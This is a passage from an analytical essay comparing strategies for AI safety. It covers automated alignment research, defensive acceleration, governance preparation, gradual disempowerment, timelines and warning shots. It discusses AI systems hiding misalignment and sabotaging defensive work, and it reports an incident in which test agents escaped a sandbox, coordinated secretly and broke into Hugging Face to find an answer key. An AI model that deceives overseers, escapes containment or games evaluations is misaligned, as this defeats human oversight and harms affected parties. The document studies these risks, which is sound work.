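Scientists in other fields have made such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they needed new experiments and a new theory to abandon the idea. They had decades to correct their error, but developers who wrongly conclude that a superintelligence is safe may not get a chance to correct theirs.

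Carlsmith agrees that these problems are serious but has several answers. The first automated researchers need only match top human experts, so people don't yet have to judge superhuman work. People can judge the researcher as well as the research, much as a reader trusts a physics textbook partly because of who wrote it. If an AI system trained on easy physics problems also gives reliable answers to harder ones that people can still check, this is some evidence that it will be reliable on problems people can't check. Automated researchers could also begin with experimental work, including work on better ways to check AI research, and use the results to take on the conceptual questions later.

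The last answer is the most promising because it gives the strategy an order, but it may not be enough. Researchers have proposed helping human judges by breaking a hard question into easier ones or by having two AI systems debate it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgement, and that nobody has a good method for combining the answers when their errors are related. Training on easier tasks has a similar weakness. An AI system that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests learns nothing about honesty if the tests are bad.

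Some of this disagreement could be tested experimentally. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI the early notes from research projects that finished after its training data ended, to see whether it reaches the right conclusions. They also propose having one team plant errors in a set of papers and another team try to find them with AI assistance. If careful reviewers regularly missed the planted errors, it would be hard to justify relying on the same process to approve a superintelligence.

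### A plan or a hope?

Carlsmith has a four-part account of how to make an AI system's motives safe, but doubts that it "even warrants the term 'plan'", because the first three parts depend on scientific progress that AI is supposed to help make. Carlsmith still thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely and should try extremely hard to do it.

The case for using AI systems to solve alignment is that it's probably no harder than solving it without them. Anyone who could align a superintelligence without help could also align a weaker system that does research, and then use its help. People who couldn't align a superintelligence alone might still be able to align the weaker system. If automated researchers fail to solve alignment, they may still produce evidence of how hard it is, which would strengthen the argument for halting AI development.

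But the strategy also needs somebody to slow down. Suppose that human researchers would take five years to align the next generation of AI and two years to build it. If AI makes both kinds of work ten times as fast, alignment takes six months and building takes about ten weeks, so alignment still finishes after the system is built. Now suppose that AI speeds up only four-fifths of the alignment work, because the rest depends on human judgement. Alignment then takes about 17 months, and the company has to wait for more than a year with a stronger system within reach, whereas OpenAI's September pause lasted less than two weeks.

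Carlsmith takes the practical dangers as seriously as the philosophical ones. A company might have excellent automated researchers but give them too little time, money or computing power, so restraint remains essential. Ryan Greenblatt's plans, which vary with a developer's lead time, start from the same concern.

Whether this is a plan or a hope depends largely on whether a company has already set aside computing power for safety, chosen what evidence would make it stop and arranged for outsiders to check that evidence. The plan is risky even then, but a company that expects to work these things out when its models are clever enough has only a hope. OpenAI's proposed documentation would move companies towards making these decisions early, particularly if a regulator enforced it.

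### Wei Dai's alternative: better judgement

The computer engineer Wei Dai worries that AI systems will become good at research before they can judge what goals it should serve. An AI system that follows instructions perfectly might still give bad advice about what values to build into its successors, or about whether to build them at all. Dai once hoped to improve AI systems' philosophical competence so that aligned systems could help people with such questions, but now thinks this may be too difficult, because nobody knows how to tell a good philosophical answer from a merely persuasive one.

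Dai has more recently suggested improving AI systems' strategic competence, the ability to judge which course of action will serve a large goal. Strategy has some of the same drawbacks as philosophy, since real-world feedback is rarely quick and people have to grade much of the work. But the aim is clearer, and developers could start with smaller planning problems that are easier to train on. A system with enough strategic competence might recognise that neither it nor its makers were ready for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own more capable successors. It could then help people arrange a global pause.

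In Dai's version, people deliberately develop the skill and the AI system works with them by offering advice and arguments, whereas other proposals say AI should refuse to do capabilities research.

Dai acknowledges that the idea could backfire, because a misaligned system with better strategic judgement would be better at taking over. The strategy therefore suits people who are fairly confident about aligning roughly human-level AI but doubt that the rest of the transition will go well. One commenter was unsure whether it would lower the risk overall. They thought a mildly superintelligent system with good strategic judgement would be far worse if it was moderately misaligned, but that the idea looks better if present alignment methods basically keep working up to that level.

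Another commenter pointed out that plenty of humans already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but lack the power to coordinate everyone else. AI advice might help, for example by suggesting terms that rival governments could accept or inspections they would trust. It would help less with a company that already knows the risks but fears falling behind its competitors. Developers would also have to choose to train a system that might produce arguments against their next product.

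## Can defences and public institutions keep up without central control?

A ban, a national project and an AI Leviathan would each give somebody the power to stop everyone else. Some people fear that power almost as much as they fear AI. They would rather leave AI in many hands and make the world harder to attack. That means speeding up protective technologies such as vaccines and secure software, and strengthening the public institutions that respond when something goes wrong.

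### From differential development to d/acc

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) called the basic idea differential technological development. He doubted that anyone could reliably ban a technology with large commercial value, but thought people could influence which inventions came first. He argued that they should delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biology, that meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before biological weapons spread.

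The idea doesn't settle what to do about AI. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could help against other dangers and people would have to face its risks at some point anyway. He didn't rule out central control either, and in the same paper he defended pre-emptive force, as a last resort, against a country that develops a world-ending technology without adequate regulation.

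*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea for people who fund and regulate research. It distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal power station. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, limit the harm it can do. Substitutes replace it, as petroleum replaced whale oil. The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives, which Sandbrink and colleagues think is sometimes possible.

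In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviewed past attempts to ban technologies and found that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it and when one authority makes the decision. Bans tend to fail when the technology is cheap, portable and profitable. None of the bans was fully effective. Advanced AI fits both descriptions, because it takes huge data centres to train but is easy to copy.

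Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants defences that don't depend on a central authority, because the authority may itself be the danger. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, gives the example of Covid, when the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He calls his approach d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, but the "d" also stands for "decentralized" and "democratic". The approach covers physical, biological and computer security, and protection against manipulation and false information.

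Buterin doesn't think spreading AI around is enough. If attacking stays easier than defending, he expects either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who never gives up power.

### The example of clean air

Air filters show what makes a technology favour defence. A filter removes new viruses as effectively as known ones, so nobody has to identify the virus first. It protects people who have never heard of the threat, and it is hard to turn into a weapon.

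In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, fast automatic testing by a factor of 3 and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects roughly 15 others when nobody has protection or immunity. An 18-fold cut would lower that to about 0.83, and a disease dies out if each case causes fewer than one more.

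But that assumes everyone is protected. If each case would infect *R* people without the measures, and the measures cover only a share *c* of the occasions when the disease could spread, each case infects *R*(1 − *c* + *c*/18) people. The table shows the coverage needed to bring that number below one, and how long it would take to reach if coverage rose by five percentage points a year, an invented rate.

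| People each case would infect without protection | Coverage needed | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 11 |
| 3 | 71% | 14 |
| 15 | 99% | 20 |

An attacker can act before buildings are refitted. One group can choose a very contagious disease, or a weapon that filters don't stop. Buterin concedes that the biological defences he proposes don't cover mosquito-sized drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules.

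Attacks may also become cheap. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) cites a research group that spent a few hundred dollars on extra training to make a freely available language model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

Nielsen attributes slow adoption to the way markets supply safety. They do it well when customers notice the danger and the company immediately bears the consequences of its mistakes, as in aviation, but badly when the harm is delayed or falls on other people. A restaurant that installs good filters pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to people its customers would have infected later. Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, has launched a programme inspired by Buterin's essay, according to 80,000 Hours, but start-ups still need customers.

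Societies have solved this kind of problem before. Nielsen points out that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014, much of it because of building rules that many people dislike. He also cites an observation that high-security laboratory space costs about $1,000 per square foot, within a small multiple of San Francisco property prices, so rich countries could afford much safer buildings. It is unclear whether they would pay for them before a disaster, and Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that even Covid didn't lead to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic.

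### Does faster progress favour the defender?

The "acceleration" in d/acc has some theoretical support. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) presents a model in which large organisations use the newest technology for defence, while small groups attack with technology that is *T* years old. If science advances at a rate *g* each year, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is

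(*s*/*o*) × (1 + *g*)^*T*

where *s* and *o* are the amounts of defensive and offensive technology that science produces. Faster progress raises the ratio even if science produces more weapons than defences, because it puts the attackers further behind.

AI could let small groups catch up. If it gives them a fraction *x* of the capabilities they would otherwise lack, the ratio becomes

(*s*/*o*) ÷ [*x* + (1 − *x*)/(1 + *g*)^*T*]

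If *s* and *o* are equal and the attackers are 20 years behind, raising annual progress from 2% to 5% increases the defenders' advantage from about 1.5 to 2.7. If AI closes half the technology gap, the same acceleration raises the advantage only from about 1.2 to 1.5, and no rate of progress could raise it above 2. Faster progress still helps defenders, but it helps less as powerful AI becomes more widely available.

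The model also counts defences that exist, even if nobody has installed them. And it assumes attackers are small and technologically behind, whereas Buterin expects the main danger to come from militaries, which often have the newest technology.

### What if the attacker is superintelligent?

Buterin's 2025 essay responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He objects that the scenario gives one AI extraordinary powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings. Similarly, he argues that once AI is very good at finding security flaws, developers can use it to remove them from software before release.

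These defences don't have to be perfect, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack with a substantial chance of failing. But Buterin says his approach can work only if the hostile AI doesn't control the local authorities responsible for physical security, can't hack every defence at once, and hasn't persuaded people that they don't need defences. To meet the last condition, he wants people, or at least important decision-makers, to have AI assistants that are loyal to them and can spot manipulation.

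Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, answered Vitalik Buterin on LessWrong. His main objection in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) is that nobody in the scenario has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Abram Demski adds in the comments that the defences would themselves come from AI, so if all the best systems were working together against people, they could fail to develop a crucial defence or produce a poor version of it.

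Tom Davidson of Forethought is more hopeful. He suggests that a company could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defensive projects and compare their list with the AI's own. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo replies that the AI could work hard on impressive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and that employees would argue about whether this was suspicious.

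Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how much a lead matters. Kokotajlo thinks trustworthy AI that was six months behind would probably lose, and that making AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson answers that a six-month delay matters little if it takes years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. Davidson's argument is stronger if the attacker needs factories and robots, but it fails if the attacker can win by hacking or persuasion.

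Defence therefore still depends on somebody solving alignment. Having several companies try would help less if they use similar methods and data, as Demski expects, because they might all fail together.

Buterin's own emergency plan also needs more central control than the name d/acc suggests. He would first make people legally liable for the harm their AI does, and perhaps extend liability to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that weren't enough, he would want to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large-scale AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all approved their continued use each week. This would be a temporary version of a global halt, and somebody would have to decide when to begin it. Convergence Analysis also suggested in 2024 that defensive acceleration might work better alongside a moratorium than alone.

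### Radical optionality: prepare now, decide later

Another strategy concentrates on governments. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want them to build up information, expertise and flexible legal powers now, while putting off heavy rules until it is clearer which ones they need. The two authors work at the Institute for Law & AI. Their published essay makes four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that AI will bring a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
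2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

An undated web preview by Winter and Bullock lists a fifth, that the benefits of such AI will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance. This one matters because the other four are reasons to prepare, but not to put off strict rules. Someone could accept all four and still want a ban in the meantime.

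The published essay instead defends waiting mainly on the grounds that governments are bad at predicting technology. California's SB-1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the legislature passing the bill, DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run reportedly cost less than $6 million.

Their main proposals are:

- **Information.** Companies would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive information to the government, and auditors would later check both. One abandoned American rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.
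- **Whistleblowers.** The law would protect employees who report a serious danger even if their company has broken no law. Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws. A company could probably have released a similar model without warning and stayed within the law.
- **Expertise.** Governments would hire more specialists than they currently need and could keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies.
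- **Testing and security.** Governments would pay for more testing of advanced models and set voluntary standards for protecting them from theft.
- **Flexible law.** Regulators could update definitions without a new act of parliament or Congress, and some rules would take effect only after a stated trigger. Congress would not block state AI laws before it had decided on a federal approach.

Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" in its budget. They think governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, because even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted could be worth funding. They are much more cautious about anything that might slow innovation.

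### Resilience without a deadline

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend similar policies for a different reason. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Factories were slow to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will face the same obstacles, since models can improve faster than hospitals, courts or companies change.

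They want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to absorb shocks and recover from them. They would put many safeguards outside the model. An AI asked to write a persuasive email often can't tell whether its user is a salesperson or a fraudster, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud.

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Winter and Bullock, want better information and more expertise in government. The two pairs disagree about how urgent this is and about who should have powerful AI. Winter and Bullock think a sudden emergency is possible and want to stop rivals from stealing models. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies meant to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because they think such policies concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points of failure.

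Fast progress in AI's abilities doesn't by itself refute their forecast, which is mostly about adoption. But AI companies have adopted AI very quickly in their own research, where they need few outside permissions. If that research produced a system able to take over, slow adoption in hospitals and courts would offer little protection.

### Would governments act in time?

Preparation is useful only if the government then acts in time. Suppose the first clear warning comes two years before AI becomes dangerous. An unprepared government that needs four years to hire experts, pass laws and set up inspections will be too late even if it starts immediately. A prepared government that needs one year can respond in time, but only if it decides to act within a year of the warning.

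Rules that take effect when AI reaches a set trigger would help, because legislators could settle part of the argument in advance. But somebody still has to choose the trigger and judge whether AI has reached it. In reply to a shorter version of the argument by Bullock (2026), one reader said that deciding when to use the option was the harder problem. Another thought that a US Supreme Court ruling in June, which ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, would make it harder to build an expert staff.

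Winter and Bullock also decided against recommending broader emergency powers, which would be the quickest to use, because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning. Their caution is reasonable, but a government that followed their advice might recognise an emergency and still lack the authority to respond. They say elected politicians should supervise the agencies, in answer to the objection that even modest new powers could tempt regulators to act too soon.

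Critics can also say that the strategy suits AI companies, which would face light paperwork now and costly rules only later, if ever. Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter laws should support these measures too, since an international ban has no realistic chance of being adopted soon and any future regulator will need good information. They don't think companies can be left to regulate themselves, because companies put shareholders first and an industry group can't force a reckless member to comply. Bullock adds that companies might prefer a competent regulator to a panicked one.

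These reasons support passing the measures more strongly than they support stopping there. Companies accept a reporting rule partly because it hardly affects what they build. By the time governments want to impose an expensive rule, those companies may be richer, more influential and harder to do without.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

Defensive acceleration and radical optionality prepare mainly for attacks, accidents and other emergencies. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their future without such an emergency.

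Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. People can therefore put pressure on them by striking, refusing orders or taking their money elsewhere. If AI does most of the work, institutions can prosper while responding less to what people want. They compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on taxpayers and often have less reason to listen to them.

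The changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that employ few people might use their profits to influence politicians, who would then have fewer reasons to protect workers or voters. This could happen even if each AI system did what its owner asked. Each owner might also have a sensible reason for using AI, because a company that kept people in charge would be slower and more expensive than its competitors.

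Bostrom had described a more extreme version in 2002, in an appendix to the paper that introduced differential technological development. He imagined competition between those who devote everything to growth and those who spend some of their resources on things they value for their own sake. Suppose two societies begin with equal wealth. One reinvests all it can and grows by 10% a year, while the other grows by 8% because it spends more on leisure and art. After 50 years the second society is 47 times richer than it was, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to 29%, and after a century it is 14%. Its people lose only influence if property rights are secure, but otherwise its rivals may eventually take what it has.

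This is a serious problem for strategies that rely on many competing aligned systems, including the one Convergence calls "cooperative development". Competition between AI developers makes it harder for any one of them to seize power, but it also puts anyone who gives up efficiency to keep people involved at a disadvantage. Ammann's *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* treats domination by one actor and "competitive erosion" as separate ways to fail. A strategy can prevent domination while making competitive erosion more likely.

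Buterin recognises part of the problem, and criticises people who want decentralised AI without a plan to stop humanity from losing power to machines. He would build AI as a tool for people instead of an independent agent, and eventually connect human brains closely to computers. But a company that prefers tools will lose business if independent agents are cheaper. Nielsen isn't sure that enhancing humans would help either, because it could speed up the same technological race.

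Aligned AI could help people notice what was happening and negotiate a response. It couldn't remove the incentive by itself, since a manager may understand the long-term danger and still need to cut costs this year. It would also help if governments prepared, for example by tracking how much income and decision-making still depended on people. But gradual change might never produce an event alarming enough to trigger emergency rules.

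Bostrom suggested taxing those who put everything into growth to protect those who don't. He thought this might require a singleton, because societies that refused to join would outgrow the rest. The singleton could, he allowed, be a democratic world government with many different groups inside it. A large coalition might be enough if it could restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Either way, people who want to avoid central control over AI may still need binding international rules about who benefits from AI.

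## Which assumptions decide between the strategies?

Two people can agree completely about how well each strategy would work and still choose different ones. Suppose they both accept these invented chances of a good outcome:

| Strategy | If alignment is hard | If alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 60% | 70% |
| Taking the lead | 20% | 85% |

One person thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment is hard, which gives taking the lead a 72% chance of ending well and a slowdown 68%. Another puts the chance that alignment is hard at 60%, which gives taking the lead 46% and a slowdown 64%. The slowdown becomes the better choice when that chance is above about 27%. Each person may think the other reckless, although they disagree only about how likely alignment is to be hard.

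A belief like this is a crux, meaning that a person who changed it would choose a different strategy. The switching point also depends on the numbers in the table. If a slowdown ended well 80% of the time when alignment is easy, perhaps because it also gave governments time to guard against coups, the switching point would be about 11%.

### Convergence's comparison

In 2024, Convergence Analysis compared three strategies in a similar way. Cooperative development relies on regulation and on many aligned AI systems to share the work of defence. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies, at least in practice, and tries to win the AI race. A global moratorium halts or greatly slows AI development above a set level of capability.

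The researchers assumed that all three were possible and that the reader had no initial preference. They then asked which would work best for different timelines and levels of alignment difficulty. Their timelines run until AI can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically useful task. They rated difficulty from 1 to 10. At levels 1–3, the training methods that companies already used would be enough. At levels 4–7, methods that were still experimental would work. At levels 8–10, alignment would need a fundamentally new approach or be impossible. This table simplifies their results:

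| Alignment difficulty | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperative development with strict oversight, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

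If AI is more than 20 years away, there is time to improve regulation and perhaps find safer kinds of AI. If time is short, it matters a great deal who wins the race when alignment is easy, and not at all when alignment is nearly impossible, because nobody could then control the result. But if time is extremely short (the researchers' example in 2024 was AI arriving in 2027), the researchers lean towards a moratorium even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse.

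The table records the researchers' judgements, which draw on published work and conversations with experts. They call the assumption of no initial preference unrealistic. They also write in one passage that strategic advantage becomes more attractive as alignment gets easier, and in another that it becomes more attractive as alignment gets harder. They may mean that it is most attractive when alignment is moderately difficult, but a reader could colour several cells differently.

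They separately ranked the strategies by how easily people working on AI governance could get them adopted. Cooperative development came first, because governments had already set up AI safety institutes and reporting rules. Strategic advantage came second, because arms races have many precedents, and a moratorium came last. This ranking doesn't affect the table, so a strategy can look best there even if nobody will adopt it. For example, a moratorium looks best when time is short, but that is also when diplomats have the least time to negotiate one.

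The strategies also differ in how easily a government can abandon them. It can turn cooperative development into a moratorium by tightening the rules, or into a race by backing its own companies. Moving from a race to cooperation or a moratorium is much harder, because rivals will have stopped trusting it. A government could end a moratorium and return to cooperative development, though hardware accumulated in the meantime might then cause a sudden jump in capabilities. The researchers think a switch from a moratorium to strategic advantage is infeasible. That seems too strong, since a moratorium that collapsed could easily turn into a new race.

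They conclude that people who are unsure should start with cooperative development. The first example shows how much keeping options open could help. Someone who puts the chance of hard alignment at 27% expects a good outcome about 67% of the time from either strategy. If they could first learn whether alignment is hard, they would choose a slowdown if it is and the lead if it isn't, and the chance of a good outcome would rise to 78%. But they gain those 11 percentage points only if they learn the answer in time and both strategies are still available.

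### Greenblatt's plans, and which world to prepare for

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) bases the choice between strategies on political will. When people in power care more about the danger, developers have more lead time for safety work before somebody builds a system that could take over.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Lead time | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
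| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and keep AI progress slow |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Concentrate on safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on alignment, then quickly hand over to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company | Less than in Plan C | Get safety research out of AI and try to make the handover safe |
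| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Try to create political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Each plan describes what to do with a given level of political will, so a safety researcher can't simply choose Plan A.

Extra time matters partly because it allows much more safety work. Hamamoto reports estimates for *AI 2040*, whose verified slowdown resembles Greenblatt's Plan A. By these estimates, the slowdown allows a million researcher-years of this work, compared with 200 in a race at nearly full speed.

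Greenblatt nevertheless advises people to concentrate on Plans C and D. This can be reasonable, because the best plan isn't always the best one to work on. In his estimates for *AI 2040*, Eli Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 72% under a verified slowdown and 25% in a race. Suppose a race is 40% likely and a research team could raise the chance of avoiding a takeover in one from 25% to 26%. The team would then improve the overall odds by 0.4 percentage points. To do as much good by campaigning, it would have to shift about 0.85 percentage points of probability from a race to a verified slowdown. Machine-learning researchers inside a company probably have a better chance of making a race safer, while experienced diplomats probably have a better chance of bringing about a slowdown.

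The choice between strategies also depends on how many people already work on each. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Max Tegmark's division of the safety community into two camps, contrasts stopping the race through international coordination with making a race go well. It argues that the second effort gets far more money, so an extra person may achieve more on the first, even if they think it less likely to succeed. The essay gives no funding figures, but its reasoning is sound. One commenter pointed out that the same reasoning applies in reverse, because if nobody were trying to make a race safer, even someone pessimistic about that work should want somebody to start it.

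Supporting a plan also takes much less effort than working on it. In a comment that Mowshowitz collected in July, Greenblatt called *AI 2040*'s slowdown unlikely but worth pushing for, partly because a weaker version would still help. Someone can hold that view and still tell company researchers to prepare for a race. It is less certain that a weaker version would help, since partial versions of the plan ended badly in some of the AI Futures Project's war games.

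### How soon?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May. It considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI on sale to the public that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks.
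- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these probabilities gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

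Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, by contrast, told 80,000 Hours that there was about an even chance of AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028. The project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), published in August, moved its forecasts slightly earlier.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because AI research is one occupation and the panel's AGI has to beat top professionals in every occupation. But that can't easily explain a gap of two decades. Kokotajlo expects automated research to produce far more capable AI soon afterwards, so most other desk jobs should be automated within years. The median expert must expect AI research to be automated later, automation to spread to other jobs more slowly, or both.

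The panel's shorter-term forecasts already look cautious. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is a reason to take the earlier dates seriously, though 2050 could still be right, since software tasks are a small part of professional work.

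Someone who accepts a 2050 timeline would choose cooperative development from Convergence's table, however hard alignment is, while someone who accepts 2028 would choose between a race and a moratorium. Short timelines also mean that today's leaders, who distrust each other, would have to make any agreement to halt.

Some people disagree less about when superintelligence will arrive than about what it could do. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, describes a chasm between people who think it would be nearly omnipotent and those who, like him, don't. Even if Lee were convinced that superintelligence will arrive in 2030, he might not be persuaded that a halt is justified.

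### How hard is alignment?

*AI 2040* was written by six people who studied the same scenarios and still disagree widely about alignment. Hamamoto reports their estimates of the risk of an AI takeover if the leading company spent a few months of its lead on safety: about 70% for Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, about 50% for Lifland and Romeo Dean, about a third for Brendan Halstead and about 20% for Greenblatt. They could still recommend the same slowdown, because people on the same side of a switching point don't need to agree on the exact risk.

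Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours several reasons for thinking a few months wouldn't be enough. Developers may repeatedly have to stop and restart training with a different design. Safe methods may also take longer or need more computing power. Most importantly, a clever system might realise it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer had to. He thinks even ten years of purely human research probably wouldn't solve the problem, but that a vast workforce of aligned, human-level AI systems might solve it in a few years. Even under *AI 2040*'s slowdown, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

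"Alignment is hard" also combines several separate claims. In the comments on *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, one reader who favours international coordination listed some of the questions that divide optimists from pessimists, including whether AI will keep accepting correction as it becomes more capable, whether it will improve itself suddenly, and how capable it must be before it can produce a demonstration that changes politics or help people coordinate. The reader was less than 75% sure of the answer to any of them.

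This crux is hard to resolve by testing because misaligned systems may hide their faults. Suppose a new system would pass a set of tests 95% of the time if alignment is easy and 70% of the time if it is hard. Someone who begins with a 40% chance that alignment is hard should lower that estimate only to 33% after a pass, which is still above the 27% switching point in the first example. After a failure, they should raise it to 80%. It is reasonable for good results to persuade few people when a dangerous system could also pass the tests, though optimists may find this frustrating.

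### Does attack beat defence?

Strategies that let many groups control AI work only if defence keeps up with attack. Convergence's researchers expect short timelines to favour attackers, because one group can use a weapon as soon as it works, while a whole society has to adopt the defence. They expect the same if alignment is hard, because trustworthy defensive AI would be harder to build. If they are right, people who think timelines are short and alignment is hard should be more doubtful about these strategies.

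The balance between attack and defence probably differs from one field to another. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo treats misuse by small groups as mostly manageable, except that biological weapons may favour the attacker. If biology is the only such field, that might justify strict controls on biological materials and on what AI models will explain about them, without a halt to other AI development. The case for a wider halt is stronger if developers can't remove the dangerous knowledge without making the model less useful.

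Cooperative development is meant to lengthen the time between a careful developer gaining a capability and everyone else gaining it. A six-month gap may be plenty for repairing software, but it would make little difference to a defence that takes ten years to install.

### Will a frightening event move governments?

Many people think governments won't restrict AI now but will after a scare. Convergence's researchers suggest agreeing on a moratorium in advance and starting it after a chosen event. Their examples include AI becoming able to replace human scientists completely and an unaligned AI deliberately causing a human death for the first time.

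A partial test came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. According to 80,000 Hours, the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to search for an answer key. In August, METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

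OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and paused some of its training. President Trump's public position changed more slowly. On 14 September, two months later, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). On 4 October he announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said he didn't mind "guardrails" if they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). Later that month he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

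Other parts of government used powers they already had. CBS News reported in October, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that leading companies should cut the share of computing power they use for AI research from around half to about 10%.

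Neither these steps nor the new dialogue with China limits how capable an AI system a company may build. It is hard to know how much the break-in contributed. California's lawsuit is directly about the break-in, but Trump's change of tone came months later, after many other developments in AI.

A model's abilities may alarm officials more than an accident does. In July, Mowshowitz wrote that the US government's response to Mythos, a model that is good at finding software flaws, would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. But when a government blocks a model's release, the company can still use the model internally or train a better one.

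The break-in makes it more believable that warnings will come before a catastrophe, but it is less encouraging about how governments would respond. If there is a 60% chance of a clear warning, and a 25% chance that it would lead to binding limits in time, then waiting for a warning has a 15% chance of producing those limits. The 25% may be too low for a worse incident, since the break-in killed nobody and most voters could ignore it. Fear could also push a government towards a national AI project instead of a halt, especially if it feared China more than AI.

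Governments would then have to stay worried. Tom Davidson of Forethought warns that presidents will change and that public support for a pause may fade. According to a comment on the LessWrong version of Mowshowitz's post, the *AI 2040* team estimates about a 50% chance that its slowdown deal would dissolve or become much weaker before 2040, or before a secret project could reach the level of top human experts if that came sooner. The team estimates about a 10% chance that such a project would reach that level undetected by 2040. On those figures, governments losing interest is a much bigger danger than cheating.

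### When does a mix of strategies help?

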